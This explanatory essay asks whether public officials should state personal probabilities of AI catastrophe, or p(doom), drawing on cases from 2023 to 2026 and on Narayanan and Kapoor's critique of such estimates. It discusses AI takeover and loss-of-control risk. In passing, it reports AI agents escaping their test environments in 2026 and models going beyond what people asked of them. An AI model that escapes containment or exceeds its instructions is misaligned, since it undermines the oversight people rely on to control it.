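# Should public officials state personal probabilities of AI catastrophe?

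## What an official is being asked for

A personal probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief that an event will happen, expressed as a number. A person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or something comparably severe is informally called p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often put numbers on their beliefs. It remained shorthand there and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about where the technology was heading. Journalists then started asking researchers and company heads for their p(doom), and soon asked people in government too.

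In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). In Britain, an interviewer asked the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, about the warning.

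An official who states a personal probability is reporting a degree of belief, not a measurement. One way to define that degree is to compare two lottery tickets with the same prize. One pays out if the event happens, the other if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100 is red. Someone who would be equally happy with either ticket when 20 of the balls are red has a personal probability of 20%. Nobody could collect the prize after extinction, but the comparison still defines what the figure means. A speaker must also choose between giving their own impression and adjusting it for what other informed people think. Hinton has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10% to 20% after such an adjustment. The choice is starker for a minister with no technical training, since her adjusted figure may be little more than a repetition of her advisers' figure.

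An institutional estimate is a probability or likelihood rating that a body issues as its own after an agreed procedure. A panel whose members privately range from 10% to 60% can settle on 30% as its answer, even if no member believes exactly that. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, came close to giving an institutional estimate in a letter to the prime minister in November 2026. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which the directors say they believe, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI "could" outrun people's capacity to supervise and restrain it unless something changes. The directors state a belief and how unsure they are of it, but they use the word "could" instead of giving a probability.

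### The event, the period and the condition

"What is your p(doom)?" sounds like a precise question. It leaves out what is supposed to happen, by when, and on what assumption.

People mean different events by "catastrophe". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. AI systems could take control and leave everybody alive. The "billion deaths" that Bill Gates warned of, and that Fox News put to senators in *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026), would be the worst disaster in history, but about seven in eight people would survive. Some speakers combine several events. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to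 cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reasonably asked what those outcomes might be.

The choice of event can greatly change the number. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. A newspaper reported the first figure in a headline as a 50% chance of "doom", and that is the figure people now associate with him.

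Two people can also seem to disagree when they don't. In a comment under King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), a reader imagines Alice, who says 90% and means that humans will lose power to AI, and Bob, who says 5% and means that AI will kill everyone. Bob thinks the loss of power is 95% likely but doesn't count it as doom. A legislator listening to them would conclude that experts are deeply divided.

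Defining the event also shows where a disagreement is real. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes. They put the chance that it kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Extinction would include a billion deaths, so their probability of extinction cannot be higher than that. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade therefore conflicts with theirs, whatever either means by doom.

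Reports can drop or change the period even when the speaker states it. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. CBS News gave no date in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words correctly but a few lines later gives the claim as a 10% chance by 2030. The same date appears in the headline of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). It may have come from Coxon's "end of the decade", posted the same day. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance by 2036 would imply only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. King mentions a podcaster who sets no period and uses the term for the chance that AI ever kills us.

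It is unclear how much attention people pay to the time period when they answer. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% when the question had no deadline. A version limited to the next 100 years produced the same median and a mean of 14.4%. Either researchers think almost all of the danger lies in the next 100 years, or many of them give about the same figure whatever the deadline.

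Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens first. Here the usual assumption is that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Suppose a minister believes that if anyone builds it, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. She also believes there is a 40% chance that someone builds it within ten years. Then the probability of catastrophe by that route is

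0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

Suppose a minister thinks superintelligence is 40% likely within ten years, and catastrophe 50% likely if it comes. Her overall estimate is then 20%. One newspaper could accurately report that she sees a 50% risk of catastrophe, and another that she sees a 20% risk. A colleague who thinks superintelligence is 80% likely in that period, and catastrophe 25% likely if it comes, would also say 20%, though he considers building superintelligence half as dangerous as she does. These calculations leave out catastrophes that don't need superintelligence, and the ten-year limit applies to when superintelligence appears, though the harm might come years later.

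Real figures have this structure, though it usually isn't shown. When Bengio gave about 20% in 2023, his inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so another input must have lowered his estimate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Most readers will take that as an unconditional forecast, but it can also be read as conditional on superintelligence arriving. The same essay argues for a pause in development, which would make no sense if he thought its arrival was settled.

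Whether anyone builds superintelligence in the next ten years depends partly on what governments do, so an official who gives an unconditional probability of catastrophe is, unlike a professor, partly forecasting her own conduct and her colleagues'. A minister might say 2% because she thinks the technology poses little danger, or because she thinks it is lethal and intends to see it banned. A probability conditional on superintelligence being built in that period separates her view of the danger from her view of the politics.

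### Who is speaking, and what they can say

The effect of stating a probability depends on the official's role. An elected legislator who states one commits nobody else. Senator Ted Cruz could repeat Elon Musk's estimate of 10% to 20%, as TMZ reported in *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), without committing the Senate or even himself to it. A minister in a cabinet system like Britain's is bound by collective responsibility, the convention that ministers defend the government's agreed position in public or resign, so her figure will sound like either the government's estimate or a sign of disagreement within the government.

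The head of an independent agency doesn't have to follow a cabinet line but does make rulings, often about AI companies. Lina Khan, whose figure was about 15%, chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Government scientists know the subject, so reporters want their view, but these scientists work for ministers. On the web page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. An outside adviser, such as a professor who sits on an official panel, keeps a separate job and can more easily claim to speak for herself. Former officials have the most freedom, though they are still identified with their old post. The note on Irving that accompanies his essay gives his government role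 before his present one.

A single number is the simplest answer an official can give. A range looks more modest, but listeners have to guess what it represents. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a range of 5% to 50% because, he says, the answer depends on the definition of doom. Another speaker might give the same range because he is unsure of the probability under a single definition. A phrase such as "meaningful risk" commits the speaker to less, since it could mean 3% or 40%. Christiano, by then a former official, used that phrase in September 2026 for the risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

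Company heads often say the probability is "not zero", which rules out almost nothing, since hardly any event has a probability of exactly zero. The phrase signals that the speaker takes the subject seriously. An official can also give reasons without a number. The AI Security Institute does this in its letter, writing that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable ones. Or the official can refuse to answer, with or without an explanation. Mixtures of these responses are common. Irving, for example, gives 50% but adds that he is "not claiming precision" and wants to show how many basic questions remain open.

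### Two opening positions

The case for answering starts from what officials owe the public. Governments spend money and write laws based on somebody's belief about how large the danger is, and citizens can hardly judge the policy without knowing that belief. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said that governments and the public should be told about the risks of AI, in a list of principles that the Prime Minister's Office published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was talking mainly about what developers disclose, but the principle could easily extend to what ministers themselves think. Describing the risk without a number also leaves officials' beliefs unclear. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September 2026 that the risks had grown (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*), complained in October of too much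 "doomerism" in Westminster (Politics Home, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*), and suggested in December that he was worried about extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*). He may have changed his mind twice, or he may have thought 5% all along. Two ministers could likewise agree that the risk is "serious" and never find out that one means 1% and the other 30%. People also draw conclusions when officials keep quiet. When Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign of treating the September warnings as pressing, Solender reported this as evidence of how little urgency they felt.

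The first objection to officials stating a probability is that the number is a guess. After offering his own figure, Hinton said that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that no standard method for calculating p(doom) exists. Defenders of the practice reply that a guess can still be an informed one. The speaker's title can then make the guess seem more authoritative than it is. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most people who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. If so, they will surely assume the same of a minister or an agency head, and many will take the figure for the institution's own, however often the speaker says "personally". The figure can also have wider effects. Investors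 may sell, and a regulator who has announced a 30% chance of catastrophe and later rules against an AI company lets its lawyers argue that she decided in advance. The speaker may also lose the audience she hoped to warn. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who bring him extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Even a sound figure can damage an official's credibility over time. An official who says 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe will not come, but a public that remembers only the warning may count each quiet year against her.

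## What officials have said about AI, 2023 to 2026

### Clifford, Khan and Christiano

On 5 June 2023 the presenter of First Edition, a news programme on the British channel TalkTV, asked Matt Clifford what percentage chance he would give that AI could wipe out humanity. Clifford answered, "I think it is not zero." He was advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on setting up a government taskforce on large AI models, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science with public money. The week before the interview, Hinton and several heads of AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

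He then turned to a danger he seemed to find more pressing. He said the models he expected within two years could lead to biological or cyber threats able to "kill many humans – not all humans". The Press Association, a British news agency, opened its story with "kill many humans" and the two-year timeline, and included "not all humans" only much further down. LBC ran the story as *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

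The business technology site Verdict used the same opening and added that society might have just two years to save the world. A few paragraphs later, it reported that Clifford believed there was a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out humanity, omitting the word "not" before "zero". The article therefore implied both that the prime minister's adviser considered extinction impossible and that the world needed saving by 2025. Clifford had mentioned no such deadline. He had used a two-year time frame when discussing weapons. He had also said that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" for computers to overtake human intelligence, meaning that it would probably take longer.

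Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, a British engineers' institution. On Twitter he wrote that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". He kept his posts, helped to lead preparations for the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted that November, and later wrote an AI plan for the next government.

The episode did Clifford little harm, but it is poor evidence that avoiding a number keeps an official out of trouble. He gave no number and still got headlines about killer weapons, because he had said something more vivid in the same answer. "Not zero" also becomes its opposite if a typist drops the "not". "About 3%" would have been harder to garble, though it would probably have become the headline. Despite the coverage, nobody learned whether Clifford thought the chance was one in a thousand or one in three.

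In November 2023, the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, asked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said about 15% and presented it as an optimist's answer.

Taken literally, this is an extraordinary belief for a serving regulator. If the event is extinction, a 15% chance means 1.2 billion expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people, about 50 million of them American. Khan's agency had begun to investigate OpenAI that summer, but over harms to consumers, such as false statements that ChatGPT produced about real people. A regulator who was mainly worried about extinction would use her powers differently. Perhaps Khan had a milder event in mind, or thought that extinction was a matter for another part of government. Or she may have answered in the spirit of the podcast, where the question is partly a game. Neither the question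 nor her answer specified an event, a period or a condition.

The answer seems to have had hardly any consequences for her, and she stayed in post until January 2025. Large technology companies had already demanded that she step aside from cases about them, but those demands concerned her public statements on competition. Her 15% still appears beside Hinton's and Bengio's figures in lists of p(doom) estimates, although hers was a lawyer's remark on a podcast and theirs are computer scientists' considered estimates.

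Paul Christiano published his probabilities of AI catastrophe in April 2023, when he ran a small research non-profit and had no government role. His estimates were more careful than Khan's because he gave separate figures for different outcomes. About a year later he was in line for a senior position at the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

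In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment. According to the story, they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the long-term future should take priority. One source also alleged that managers had rushed the hiring through without telling anyone.

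The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge" but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people were threatening to resign. Some readers pointed out at the time that two disgruntled employees would be enough to make the story true. Others found it broadly believable because a threat to resign is fairly concrete. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety that April, and no mass resignation came to light.

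Christiano got the job, and the reported complaint was about his associations and didn't mention his 50% estimate, so the case isn't evidence that officials lose jobs for stating a probability. Still, the article helps explain why such a figure would be unwelcome at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as those on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he also sympathised with the scientists, saying that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research" and the government was now asking it to evaluate hypothetical risks. Scientists who have spent their careers working out how wrong a measurement might be have some reason to worry when a new colleague is famous for a personal probability of catastrophe with no margin of error.

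### The warnings of September 2026

The next numbers came from people inside the companies, and officials had to react. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a period at OpenAI. Solender reported that he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. His best-known sentence is about what AI's builders "earnestly believe" could happen by the end of the decade. It is a claim about other people's beliefs, and with the word "could", it does not give a probability.

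Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, on the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate is better formed than most because he named the event, gave a period and made clear that he was speaking for himself. However, he gave only a lower bound, so he could have meant 11% or 60%.

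Coxon's posts had drawn 150 million views by that Thursday. Lawmakers who seldom join arguments about AI responded, and Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the same companies. It is hard to say how much the 10% figure contributed. Coxon had already provoked a strong reaction without giving a number, and his resignation, the money he gave up and the bluntness of his claim would each have attracted attention.

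As President Trump left Dallas on the Thursday, reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that the United States might lose to China, though he thought it had a lead of about a year. The following Monday he went further, writing on social media that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

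Trump's post implies a personal probability of roughly zero, since a hoax isn't going to happen. It is the most confident estimate any official gave in those weeks, and Trump offered no more method for it than Hubinger did for his. Anyone who objects to officials stating unsupported numbers should object to this too, but people tend not to because a flat denial doesn't look like an estimate.

The post was also hard to square with the rest of what he wrote that day. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Neither would be necessary if the danger were a hoax. Perhaps he thought the danger was real but under control, which would be a different belief and one worth knowing about. Still, his actions were consistent with the denial. Late in September he signed an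 agreement with AI companies that set out voluntary steps and largely let them police themselves (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke on the same Thursday as Trump, at a defence industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of fears about AI, all of which had now "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He grouped the fear that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work with the fear that it would destroy humanity. This made it easy to dismiss both, though a person could believe one and not the other. The headline in Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), is firmer than his remarks. Michael allowed that AI might do harm, but thought that the free market, cooperation across the industry and work with government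 could reduce it.

Michael's position also affected how people would interpret his answer. He had helped to lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models. The department had since declared the company a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic was suing in two courts to overturn that declaration. The warning he was discussing came from people who worked for Anthropic or had just left it. If he had given a low probability of extinction, it would have looked like part of the dispute, while a high one would have helped Anthropic.

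### What members of Congress said

Members of Congress responded mostly with proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, including the government's AI safety researchers, discussed a bill on "catastrophic risks" on the television programme The View. He was writing it with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

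These reports don't quote any of the officials giving a probability of their own. Cruz came closest, but he was repeating Elon Musk's range of 10% to 20%. One of the 535 members of Congress may well have given a figure somewhere, since nobody keeps a full record of their podcasts and town halls. If so, it attracted no attention, which is a little surprising because almost anything on the subject made news that month.

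An official's policy proposal is only weak evidence of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might support a pause because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is enormous, while someone who puts it at 30% might oppose a pause because they think China would build the same systems anyway. Representative Nathaniel Moran wrote both that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI" and that "we need AI to flourish", and either statement is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk.

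The plainest statement of belief that Solender collected came from the senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, who spoke anonymously in order to be candid and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." This lawmaker was hiding scepticism, whereas people who want officials to speak up usually assume they are hiding alarm. A Democrat whose colleagues were demanding urgent action had as much reason to keep quiet about a low estimate of the risk as a Republican would have had about a high one.

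In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, posted on 19 November 2026, Oz Amram, who posts on LessWrong, counts 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (about 28%) in the next Congress who have made statements that take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. He gives each member a letter grade and counts those with an A or a B.

Amram had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do all the work first, drawing partly on members' posts on Twitter. He then checked nearly every senator's grade, changed a few, and checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. His checks may have missed statements that Claude failed to find, so some members may be more concerned than their grades suggest. Amram also designed the scale alone. He calls the results "encouraging" and hopes for legislation in 2027, and a sceptic might have drawn the line between a B and a C elsewhere. Using Anthropic's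 model to grade politicians' responses to a warning from Anthropic's staff is also slightly awkward, though nothing suggests that this skewed the result.

Even a perfect count of this kind would not show how likely members think a catastrophe is. Amram gives a strong A to Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, and quotes him: "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Schumer gets a B. Van Hollen has spoken more forcefully, but he might think extinction 2% likely and Schumer 10%. The tracker records how seriously members talk about the danger. That is probably enough for a campaigner deciding whom to lobby, but a voter who wants to know whether a senator's policy fits the senator's beliefs would need more.

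### A minister gives reasons

At the Labour Party's conference in Liverpool at the end of September, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was asked about Coxon's claim (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Narayan replied that when people in the laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He said he was "much more focused" on a steady rise in cyberattacks. He was also concerned that the spread of AI tools would make biological and chemical attacks easier, and about models that go beyond what people have asked them to do. He said the "logical loops you have to jump through" to get to extinction were "quite significant and severe".

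Narayan explained his thinking more fully than any other serving official in this period. He ranked the dangers and put extinction low because, he said, many things would have to go wrong in turn. Others can dispute that reasoning. Coxon, for example, could reply that fewer steps are needed, or that each is more likely than Narayan supposes.

The reason still leaves a very wide range of probabilities open. Suppose that extinction takes five steps, and that each has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of all five is

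0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

If each step has an 80% chance instead, the result is about 33%. Five steps sounds demanding in either case, and a minister could honestly call both risks significant and severe. But a government that believed the second figure would presumably drop most of its other business. If he had given a rough number, or even said "well under 5%", listeners would have known which kind of chain he had in mind.

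Giving a figure would have caused Narayan some difficulty, because it would have raised the question of whether the prime minister shared it. The answer he gave suited the government's line that Britain would improve its testing of AI models and bring countries together through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies the following year. The magazine took its headline from the advice to "harden and build defenses" and placed the remark about logical loops, which was the actual answer to the question, well down the page. Clifford had fared much worse, probably because his remarks, unlike Narayan's, included a phrase about killing people.

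The lack of a number also makes it hard to tell whether Narayan's later remarks, the October complaint about "doomerism" and the December worry about extinction, marked a change of mind. If he had said 2% in September, an interviewer could have asked in December what the figure was now and what had moved it, a simple question that would have been hard to avoid. Having started from "significant and severe", he could truthfully say that he had always been worried to some degree.

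### The New York hearing and Irving's essay

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI before all 51 of its members, its first full-council hearing since 2022. The council was considering ten AI bills. Three former researchers testified. Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena.

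Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported Coxon's and Turner's estimates. Coxon told the council that "on the current path" he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control to AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He therefore put the probability of losing control above 50% if nothing changed, but gave no probability for extinction. His statement was much more precise than his September posts and, unlike them, expressed his own belief. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

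Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, and could not put a number on the worst-case risk. Most worked on policy, but according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic was to send Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Few people are better placed to estimate that risk. Less than a month earlier, Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, had publicly posted his estimate of "more than 10%". The difference is probably that Hubinger was speaking for himself and the witnesses were speaking for their employers. A company has no personal probability, and if it has never followed a procedure for agreeing on an estimate, its representative can truthfully say it has none. A council member who wanted to know whether the representative had a personal estimate would have to ask for that specifically.

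Jumaane Williams, who as New York City's Public Advocate is an elected watchdog over the city's government, tried another way to find out what the companies believed. He asked the four witnesses which guardrail they would fight hardest, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The answers could reveal quite a lot about a company's priorities without anybody having to estimate anything. They wouldn't reveal how dangerous the company thinks its product is, since a firm might resist a rule because it is expensive, is badly drafted, or would help a competitor.

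The hearing also shows that officials can put other people's beliefs on the public record, rather than giving or refusing to give a number themselves. The council had the power to compel attendance, but SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it. Each member still had to privately turn "more likely than not", "one in three" and four noncommittal responses into a judgement about ten bills, and could vote without disclosing that judgement.

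Two days before the hearing, Geoffrey Irving published his essay in TIME, writing that recent warnings were "understating the severity of the situation" and that what people do over the next two to ten years would determine the outcome. The next day, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) carried his estimate in a headline as a "50% chance we all die" because of AI. The headline omitted Irving's "about" and also "smarter-than-human", the closest thing to a condition in his sentence. It described him only as an expert, so people who read no further would not have learned that he had until recently been chief scientist of the British government's institute for testing AI.

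While still in that post, Irving called AI alignment an urgent and under-resourced problem when the institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025. He said that progress was too slow and warned that highly capable systems could act in ways beyond human control. The announcement gave no probability, and someone who thought catastrophe either 5% or 50% likely could have written it. Irving may have reached his figure only in 2026, when AI agents were escaping from their test environments, or he may have held it all along. Part of the difficulty is that the 2025 statement was too vague for anything he said later to contradict it.

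### Before, during and after office

The cases here don't quite support the idea that officials give numbers only when they are out of office. Of the three people who held a public post and gave their own probability of AI catastrophe, Christiano did so before taking the post, Khan while she held it, and Irving after he left.

The comparison changes when it includes people who gave no number. Clifford, Trump, Michael, Narayan and the members of Congress whom reporters quoted in September 2026 all spoke about the danger while in office without giving a figure of their own. Khan, who gave one while in office, is the exception. Holding office may not be the reason the others gave none, however. Christiano and Irving are technical researchers from a field in which people casually ask each other for probabilities, while Narayan and Cruz are politicians who might have no figure in mind even outside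 government. The sample is also skewed towards numbers, because they are easy to remember and list, while vaguer answers from other officials have probably been forgotten.

The better test is to compare what the same person said in and out of government. Irving fits the suspicion, since he expressed general alarm while in government and gave a figure of 50% after he left. Christiano fits it less well. He gave detailed figures before he joined, but after leaving he spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of losing control soon, even though he was free to give a number. Two people are too few to settle the matter. At most, the record shows that serving officials rarely give numbers, and that technical staff who have them tend to publish them before or after their service.

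If that is right, the public doesn't hear the estimate when it would be most useful. While Irving was at the institute, members of Parliament could have asked him what evidence supported a 50% estimate and which of the institute's projects might lower it. Ministers would have had to explain why their policy made sense if their chief scientist was right, or why they thought he was wrong. Now they can treat the figure as a private citizen's opinion. In that post, he also had early access to information about new models, which goes out of date within months.

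Probabilities that people state before taking office are useful because they show the public what an appointee believes before the appointment, but they become outdated. Christiano made his estimates a month or so after the release of GPT-4, and people still quote them as his view, though he has since joined and left the government. A young scientist who watched the fuss over his appointment might well decide that anyone who hopes for a government job should never publish an estimate.

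A former official who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% has a much stronger reason to write an essay about it than one who thinks it is 1%, and an editor has more reason to print it. If most people with inside knowledge give their estimates only after they leave office, the public will hear disproportionately from those who left worried, and will have no way of knowing how many of their colleagues disagree.

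There are defensible reasons for waiting. A chief scientist who announced a 50% chance of extinction would make it hard for the institute to present its test results as neutral, and the AI companies whose models it examines might cooperate less. When the institute's directors warned the prime minister in November 2026 that AI "could" outrun human control, Irving's 50% estimate was already in print. Readers of their letter cannot tell whether they think his estimate is right or ten times too high.

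## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be justified or checked

If the directors of the AI Security Institute had told the prime minister whether they agreed with Irving's 50%, he could reasonably have asked how they knew. An engineer who gives a bridge a 1% chance of failing can point to load tests and the record of similar bridges. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can offer comparable evidence for AI, and conclude that governments should not base decisions on such probabilities.

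Narayanan and Kapoor care about justification as well as accuracy. They think a government owes reasons to the people it restricts, and should not restrict anyone because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, the researchers and small firms that rely on those models would lose a great deal, and they would want a better reason than a forecaster's 10% estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts, and they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability. But they argue that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI by induction, deduction or judgement.

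### Induction, deduction and judgement

Induction means estimating a probability from how often something has happened in similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of comparable drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%. AI has never driven a species to extinction, so forecasters have used other classes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anybody will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

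They are right about extinction, but as they admit, the problem is a matter of degree and shrinks for smaller events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also be classed as one more case of a country leaving an international agreement. Software faults have already disrupted hospitals and airports, so someone estimating the chance of an AI-caused infrastructure disaster has past incidents to count. An official asked about "catastrophe" may therefore have decent evidence or none, depending on how she defines the word.

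Deduction starts from a model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation, though nobody has seen one hit. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relationship between size and frequency. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

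AI offers no such regularity. Some researchers assume that AI needs about as many computations as a human brain to match people, and use that to predict when it will. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were true, it would not show whether people could keep control. Narayan's "logical loops" are also a kind of model, but somebody still has to judge how likely each step is.

The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates made this way "feelings dressed up as numbers". Hinton seems to agree. Scribner quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

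Gut feelings might still be useful evidence if informed people shared them. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether they do by having experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spend months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and about three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

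A forecaster who cannot explain her judgement can sometimes point to her record, but a good record on elections is no reason to believe her if she announces that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always states it exactly and one who never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be reliably ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

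That goes too far. The habit does not show in the overall score because it affects only one question in a hundred, but anyone can pick out the questions on which the cautious forecaster said 1% and count how many of the events happened. If she gave 1% on 2,000 questions, her forecasts would imply 20 events and only about 10 would occur, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. However, hardly anybody has 2,000 scored forecasts of rare events, let alone of events that resemble an AI takeover, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds in practice.

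Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. Forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor set that possibility aside because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. Their argument therefore no longer rests on evidence alone. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in either of their claims, that restrictions are unnecessary and that they would probably make things worse.

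### What experts say now

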